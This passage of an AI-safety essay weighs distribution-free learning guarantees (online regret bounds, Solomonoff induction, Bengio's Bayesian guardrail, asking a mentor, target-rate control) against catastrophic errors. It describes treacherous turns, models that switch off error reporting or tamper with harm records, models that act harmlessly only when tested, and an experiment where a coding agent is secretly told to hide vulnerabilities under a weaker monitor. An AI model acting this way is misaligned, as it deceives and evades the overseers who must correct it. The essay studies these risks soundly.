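The new figure looks much worse than 99.9 per cent, but the same audit could support both. If the filter also judged the 2,940 harmless requests correctly, it made no errors in 3,000 cases, and its error rate over the whole log was at most 0.1 per cent. The 4.9 per cent comes from applying the zero-failure bound to only the 60 dangerous requests, which are a random sample of all the dangerous requests in the log.

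The claim still relies on the reviewers' judgement of what is dangerous, and it does not apply to December. To extend it to December, the developer needs either another audit or a limit on how much the traffic can change, with some evidence that the traffic will stay within it.

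## Would a guarantee without distributional assumptions make an AI system safe?

A bound that holds for every sequence of requests would cover December's requests as well as November's without a new audit, however much the traffic changed. That would remove one way for a safety argument to fail, but the bound would still allow some errors, and a single error can be disastrous.

### Twenty mistakes in a million decisions

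Suppose an agent makes a million decisions, and a theorem limits it to 20 mistakes on any sequence of cases, as the bound for the halving algorithm does with a class of about a million rules. The agent is right at least 99.998 per cent of the time, even if an attacker picks every case. This is excellent if a mistake means a misfiled email. But if one of the decisions is whether to release a pathogen from a laboratory, that decision could be one of the 20 mistakes.

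A mistake can also make the theorem inapplicable, because the theorem assumes that someone corrects the learner. If the agent's seventh mistake is to switch off the system that reports errors, it receives no more corrections and can be wrong in every later decision.

### Christiano's online guarantee

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later founded the Alignment Research Center, said in an exchange about his research agenda that he wanted an online guarantee. Such a guarantee holds over the sequence of tasks a system actually encounters, and he expected those tasks to shift over time. He thought neural networks already behaved roughly as a regret bound would require, provided developers kept retraining them on new cases. He saw a small number of errors as the harder problem, especially an error in which the model dismantles the mechanism meant to correct it.

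Christiano's agenda, iterated amplification, builds a strong overseer out of many copies of a weaker model. The copies split a hard question into easier ones and combine the answers. Developers then train a new model to imitate the result, and the process repeats. To prevent disasters, Christiano would have the overseer search for inputs on which the new model would behave malignly.

An average-case guarantee might be enough for that search. An overseer that misses the flaw in 10 per cent of searches is very different from a new model that misbehaves on 10 per cent of its inputs, because the developer can search again. If the failures were independent, five searches would all miss the flaw only one time in 100,000.

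But an online bound does not make the failures independent. The programmer Wei Dai pointed out that if a learner's total regret is 1,000 below the proven limit, its next 1,000 answers can all be wrong without breaking the bound. Christiano agreed, and replied that a developer would then need 1,001 searches, which would probably still be a tiny part of the whole training run.

Dai also asked where the feedback would come from, since the standard bounds he had read about assume that the learner sees its loss after every prediction. Christiano proposed evaluating a random subset of the answers, which gives a weaker bound. In the example above, if reviewers check a random 1 per cent of decisions, they still catch at most 20 mistakes, but the expected total can reach 2,000.

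Dai also objected to the word "most". Christiano hoped to show that the model was benign at most steps of its training. Dai replied that if "most" means 99 per cent and there are more than 100 steps, a malign model may still appear at some of them. Christiano proposed freezing a model that seems fine and running the search on it for much longer. That deals with the choice of step, but a frozen model gets no further corrections. Christiano himself said that a system trained for a while and then deployed could perform arbitrarily badly until it received corrective data, which would generally be impossible after a catastrophe.

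Dai wondered whether training could use up all the allowed mistakes before release. It could in the example with 20 suspicious phrases, where the developer sends one request for each phrase, reviewers judge them, and the filter has nothing left to learn. Christiano called this extremely infeasible for a real model, because nobody knows the model's exact regret bound and the developer would have to find every mistake it could make.

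So some mistakes remain to be corrected after release, when, as Dai observed, human feedback may be very slow compared with how fast the AI works. The developer must then either hold the system back or let it continue without enough correction. Christiano accepted that a shift in the tasks could have this effect. He was fairly optimistic that people's role in training could be reduced to answering very simple questions, which a model could learn to answer well under any distribution. He thought there was a better than even chance of either achieving this or removing people from the process altogether, if iterated amplification worked at all.

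Christiano proposed using an online guarantee to handle drift and the search to handle disasters. He never claimed that the guarantee would be enough. But the search also requires a form of realizability, since some model in the class must be able to search well.

### A predictor that needs no i.i.d. assumption

A good enough learner might still make so few errors that none of them matter. We can test this possibility with *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised learner that is a Bayesian mixture of all computable predictors, in which a program of k bits gets a prior weight of about 2^(−k). No computer can run it, but its guarantee is easy to prove.

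Measure a predictor's loss on each observation as −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened. If a program has weight w, the mixture gives every sequence at least w times the probability that the program gives it. Taking logarithms,

> total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of the program + log₂(1/w).

The mixture loses at most about 1,000 bits more than a 1,000-bit program does, however long the sequence. The proof doesn't require i.i.d. data, so strictly speaking there is no distribution that could shift.

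Yet the mixture can still fail when an error matters most. Suppose one program always predicts correctly, and another makes the same predictions until a certain situation arises, such as the first time people act on an answer without checking it. Until then, both programs fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. If the second program began with 15 times the weight of the first, and the two hold nearly all the weight, the mixture then predicts the wrong answer with 94 per cent confidence.

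This uses 4 bits of the mixture's allowance. The next observation, if there is one, would correct the mixture. A wrong answer has no serious consequences in training but may have them in use. A program that can detect this difference can behave well until the difference matters and then stop. AI safety researchers call this change of behaviour a *treacherous turn*. It resembles the effect of a distribution shift, but dropping the i.i.d. assumption does not prevent it.

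People have disagreed about whether the two are the same problem. Evan Hubinger, who coined the term *inner alignment* for the problem of making a trained model pursue the intended goal, once wrote that he wanted to define it in terms of the lack of worst-case guarantees in deep learning. A critic replied that this would merge two distinct problems. Models can fail on new inputs without containing anything that pursues a goal, as the filter does when it misjudges requests in a cipher. And if the treacherous program can win inside an ideal Bayesian mixture, deep learning's poor control over which model it produces cannot be the only cause. Hubinger answered that he had not changed his definition. He agreed that other things also go wrong without worst-case guarantees, but said inner alignment worried him most.

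A theorem for arbitrary sequences can limit how long the filter keeps misjudging the cipher, provided it keeps receiving corrections. The theorem is much less useful against a model whose first serious error prevents any correction.

### Trusting the most pessimistic plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, also use a Bayesian mixture, but they rely on its most pessimistic plausible member. They picture a committee whose members hold different theories of the world. All the theories fit the data, and one is true. A majority vote may overrule the member who holds the true theory, but the highest estimate of harm that any member gives cannot be below the true probability. A guardrail can then block every action for which this estimate is above a threshold.

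With enough theories, at least one will predict disaster from any action, so the guardrail must also consider how plausible each theory is. For i.i.d. data, it picks the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. Once the true theory has the highest posterior, the chosen theory must predict at least as much harm as the true one, because its product is at least as large and its posterior is no larger. Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory eventually has the highest posterior and keeps it, if there are countably many distinct theories and the true one has a positive prior. The theorem does not give the number of observations this takes.

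When the data are not i.i.d., the true theory may never take the lead, but it is unlikely to fall far behind. The inverse of its posterior does not increase on average, which implies

> Pr[the posterior of the true theory ever falls below δ times its prior] ≤ δ.

The guardrail therefore ranks the theories by posterior. It keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is below δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in this set forever, so the most pessimistic theory in the set never underestimates the harm.

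This result drops the i.i.d. assumption but keeps a probability distribution. The data may come from any process, with any dependence on what the agent does, as long as that process is one of the theories. The lower the prior probability of the true theory, the more cautious the guardrail has to be. With 1,024 equally probable theories and 95 per cent confidence, α must be below about 0.00005. If the true theory needs a 1,000-bit program and has a prior probability of 2^(−1000), α must be smaller than 10^(−302), and the guardrail would have to account for a huge number of theories that the data have made very improbable.

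Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. The average payout of each arm depends on a hidden list of ten binary digits, and each possible list is one of the 1,024 theories. A payout above a certain limit makes the machine explode and ends the game, which otherwise lasts up to 25 rounds. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with α close to zero, as the guarantee requires, prevented nearly all explosions, but only by rejecting almost every action, so the agent earned little. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. For values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that averages over the theories.

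The treacherous program has a counterpart in this framework. One theory may predict when harm occurs, and a rival may predict when harm is *recorded*. Their predictions match as long as the recording works. If an agent tampers with the records, the new data favour the rival, and a guardrail that followed the leading theory would ignore unrecorded harm. But for a small enough α, the set very probably still contains both theories up to the first act of tampering. If the theory of real harm counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block that act before it happens. This is an advantage over the plain mixture, which does not give the less probable theory a veto.

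### Training the predictor

Nobody can compute the posterior exactly, so developers would train a neural network to approximate it, and that network might be dangerous. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address this possibility in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They fix a harmful event and call a predictor dangerous if its answers, after passing the guardrail, raise the log-odds of that event by more than a set amount compared with giving no answers.

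They sort all possible predictors into bands by training loss. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be a limit on the factor by which training can raise that fraction within a band. Then at every step of training,

> Pr[the current predictor is dangerous] ≤ C · R.

The proof takes a few lines because C and R are defined as the quantities it needs. The argument for a small R is that these harms require many coordinated errors. In one example, a chatbot harms 100 users by giving each of them 100 badly judged replies. If 1 per cent of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 10^(−20,000).

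Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. But a small R depends heavily on the errors being nearly independent. A predictor that underestimates one kind of psychological harm might make all 10,000 errors for the same reason, and the fraction of such predictors could be much closer to 1 per cent.

The argument for a small C is that training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers, so nothing steers it towards the dangerous ones. This argument is plausible, and it rules out the most obvious way of producing a scheming model. However, developers cannot compute C or R in practice. Searching for dangerous predictors could refute a claim that R is small but could not confirm it.

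The theorem also avoids distribution shift by measuring harm by what the ideal posterior predicts rather than what actually happens, so the developer need not assume that deployment resembles training. But if the data contain too little about some hazard, the posterior may underrate it, and the theorem gives no protection against it. The theorem also leaves out harm from honest mistakes and deliberate misuse, and the analysis does not cover adversarial queries.

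### Asking a mentor

An agent can learn about a dangerous action without trying it by asking for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. The agent's payoff in each round is its probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these payoffs is its probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether minus the agent's.

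The product is a much stricter measure than an average, because small risks in each round add up over a long run. The usual goal in online learning is for total regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so it may still grow without limit. Plaut and colleagues want total regret to shrink to zero.

Their first result is that, in the worst case, any agent that asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. This holds even when the inputs are i.i.d. and the agent knows all of them in advance, so the difficulty doesn't come from distribution shift.

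The proof divides the numbers from 0 to 1 into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and learning which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent predict which is safe in the next. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the agent asks the mentor for help 1,000 times. The agent then has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds. A wrong action's chance of causing catastrophe can average 1 in 40,000 without changing too abruptly from one input to the next. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 0.001 per cent, while the mentor's is 100 per cent.

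The positive result adds assumptions that exclude this example. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class with finite Littlestone dimension, although finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are smoothed so that an adversary cannot choose them exactly. The policy must also allow *local generalization*, meaning that an action the mentor would take in a similar situation must be nearly as safe in the current one, with a loss at most proportional to the distance between the two.

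The agent mostly follows a version of Hedge that learns only from the mentor's answers. The agent asks for help at random times, and also whenever it is about to take an action that the mentor has never chosen in a similar enough situation. Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the danger of each one. When the Littlestone dimension is finite, this works even if an adversary picks every input.

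If n numbers describe a situation, then apart from constants, logarithmic factors and the spread of the inputs, the limits over T rounds are

> regret: T^(−1/(2n+1)); questions to the mentor: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

For n = 1 and a million rounds, these come to 0.01 and 100,000. For n = 10, they come to 0.52 and about 720,000, and reducing the regret to 0.01 would take 10⁴² rounds. Describing a real situation usually takes far more than ten numbers, so the theorem proves that the approach can work but doesn't provide a usable safety margin.

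In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to agents whose actions permanently change what happens next. They prove that both the regret and the number of questions the agent asks grow more slowly than the number of rounds. Plaut's 2026 research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, illustrates the difficulty with a permanent choice between two doors. One gives a reward of 1 in every later round and the other a reward of 0. An agent that can learn only by trying cannot tell which is which before it chooses.

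If the mentor knows the right door, an agent that picks the wrong one with probability q loses about qT on average, so the theorem implies that q must approach zero. But this regret is still a sum of lost rewards, so an agent that ruins everything with 1,000 of a million rounds left loses only about 1,000, which a bound of order √T would allow.

Plaut describes a 2026 result by Liaw and Plaut for an agent that has no mentor and can only act or fall back on a safe default. The agent explores a region around the situations it was trained on and abstains far outside that region. Its regret again grows more slowly than the number of rounds, but this proof, unlike the one with a mentor, assumes that the situations are i.i.d. It also assumes that rewards change gradually with distance from the training situations.

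Both approaches need the agent to recognise an unfamiliar situation, which proved difficult in experiments Plaut reports. In a video game, an agent learned to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ran past it to the end. Using several established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs to decide when to ask for help worked no better than asking at random. Asking when the agent was unsure of its next move worked better, but even the best methods had only moderate success.

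An agent with bad intentions could also avoid asking. Plaut accepts this objection and replies that the method is meant for training an agent that is uncertain about its goal, not for catching one that already has the wrong goal.

### Holding an agent to a target rate

Overman and Bayati keep the ordinary average, but their method needs no class of rules that contains the truth. As described earlier, it raises a caution parameter λ after each harmful action and lowers it slightly after each harmless one. What makes the proof work is a fallback action, such as doing nothing, which must be harmless in every situation. Let λ_max be the level of caution at which the agent always chooses the fallback, λ₀ the starting level and η the step size. For any sequence of situations, after t actions,

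> average loss ≤ α + ((λ_max − λ₀)/η + 1)/t.

In the main experiment, a coding agent wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems, using a different amount of effort for each patch. Half the time, it had secret instructions to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough patch. A weaker model scored each patch in ten calls, and the method chose which patch to use. With a target of 5 per cent, the method used a vulnerable patch in 5.0 per cent of cases, compared with 55 per cent when the agent used its most thorough patch.

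The guarantee held up well when conditions changed. In another test, the chance of secret instructions jumped from 20 to 80 per cent partway through. The method stayed within about 2 percentage points of its target, while a majority vote with an adjustable threshold far exceeded it. In a text adventure game with a target of 10 per cent, oversight reduced the rate of avoidable ethical violations from 21.5 to 10.9 per cent, and the agent kept most of its reward.

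But a system can meet the target and still be unsafe. A rate of 5.0 per cent across 300 problems means 15 vulnerable patches. In return, the method solved about 43 problems, seven more than the fallback of always using the least thorough patch. If a single vulnerability could let an attacker into a bank, the fallback would be the better choice.

Setting the target to zero does not solve this. Suppose λ starts at 0, must reach 3 before the agent always falls back, and moves in steps of 0.3. The formula then allows a total of 3/0.3 + 1 = 11 harmful actions. Larger steps reduce the number, but the limit stays above one as long as the agent starts below λ_max, because the method raises λ only after harm has happened. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

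The method also needs feedback about the harm. Overman and Bayati prove that a bounded delay in this feedback adds only a temporary term to the limit, and that random errors have little effect if they cancel out on average. One-sided errors are worse because they bias the measured rate. If reviewers miss half of the vulnerabilities, the method will hold the observed rate at 5 per cent while the true rate is 10 per cent.

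### Estimating failures that nobody has found

Even if the i.i.d. premise is true, random tests can miss a very rare failure that a widely used system will eventually meet.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of such failures from the structure of the network, without finding an input that causes one. For instance, an action might be catastrophic only if 20 internal quantities are all very large. If each is very large on 1 per cent of inputs and they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^(−40), which is too small to measure by testing.

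One version of the method approximates the activity in each layer of the network by a normal distribution and uses that to estimate the distribution in the next layer. The approximation can be badly wrong when layers share information. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next computes it again and checks that the two results agree. They always agree, but a method that doesn't account for the connection treats them as two independent coin tosses and estimates a 50 per cent chance of agreement. In the experiments the report describes, the new methods had not beaten importance sampling, a standard technique that samples rare inputs more often and corrects for the oversampling.

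The proposal still depends on a distribution D, which the developer has to specify. The Alignment Research Center suggests a broad one, such as the inputs produced by a team trying to provoke failures. Even if the team never succeeds, its procedure may have a small chance of success that the method could estimate. This would help against a model that behaves harmlessly only when it detects a test, because its detection would occasionally be wrong. But a model might instead misbehave only on one particular input that the team cannot produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, and an estimate under the team's distribution would then be useless.

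The method also needs a program that recognises catastrophic actions, though it doesn't have to recognise many of them. Even if it recognises only one in a trillion, a sufficiently sensitive estimate could still show that something is wrong. But if the model can identify a kind of catastrophe that the program can never recognise, the estimate will miss it.

### What replaces the distribution

None of these proposals needs a sample that matches deployment, but each needs something else instead. Bengio and colleagues' 2024 bounds rely most on realizability, which means the prior must include the true theory. If the prior gives that theory a low probability, the guardrail is nearly unusable. The guardrail can, however, act before any harm occurs, and it can work without a single interpretation of "harm" being fixed at the start. The 2026 theorem shifts much of the difficulty to two numbers that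 nobody can measure.

Overman and Bayati's method requires the least knowledge of the world. It needs only a harmless fallback action, overseers who can distinguish that action from others, and reliable reports of harm. It therefore suits frequent errors that people can detect and repair, but it still requires errors to be reversible.

Plaut's work with a mentor relaxes that requirement the most. The mentor gives feedback before the dangerous action, and only when the agent asks, so nobody has to wait for a disaster or label every decision. The method needs a competent mentor and a reliable measure of unfamiliarity, and for now the agent asks far too many questions. A hospital or a car company might be able to provide the mentor. Measuring unfamiliarity reliably is still a research problem, and the experiments with the coin suggest that existing detectors will not solve it.

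Nobody has removed the need for a specification, which in these proposals is a harmful event, a loss, a catastrophe detector or the example of a trusted person. If the specification leaves out a kind of harm, the guarantee does not cover that harm under any distribution or for any sequence.
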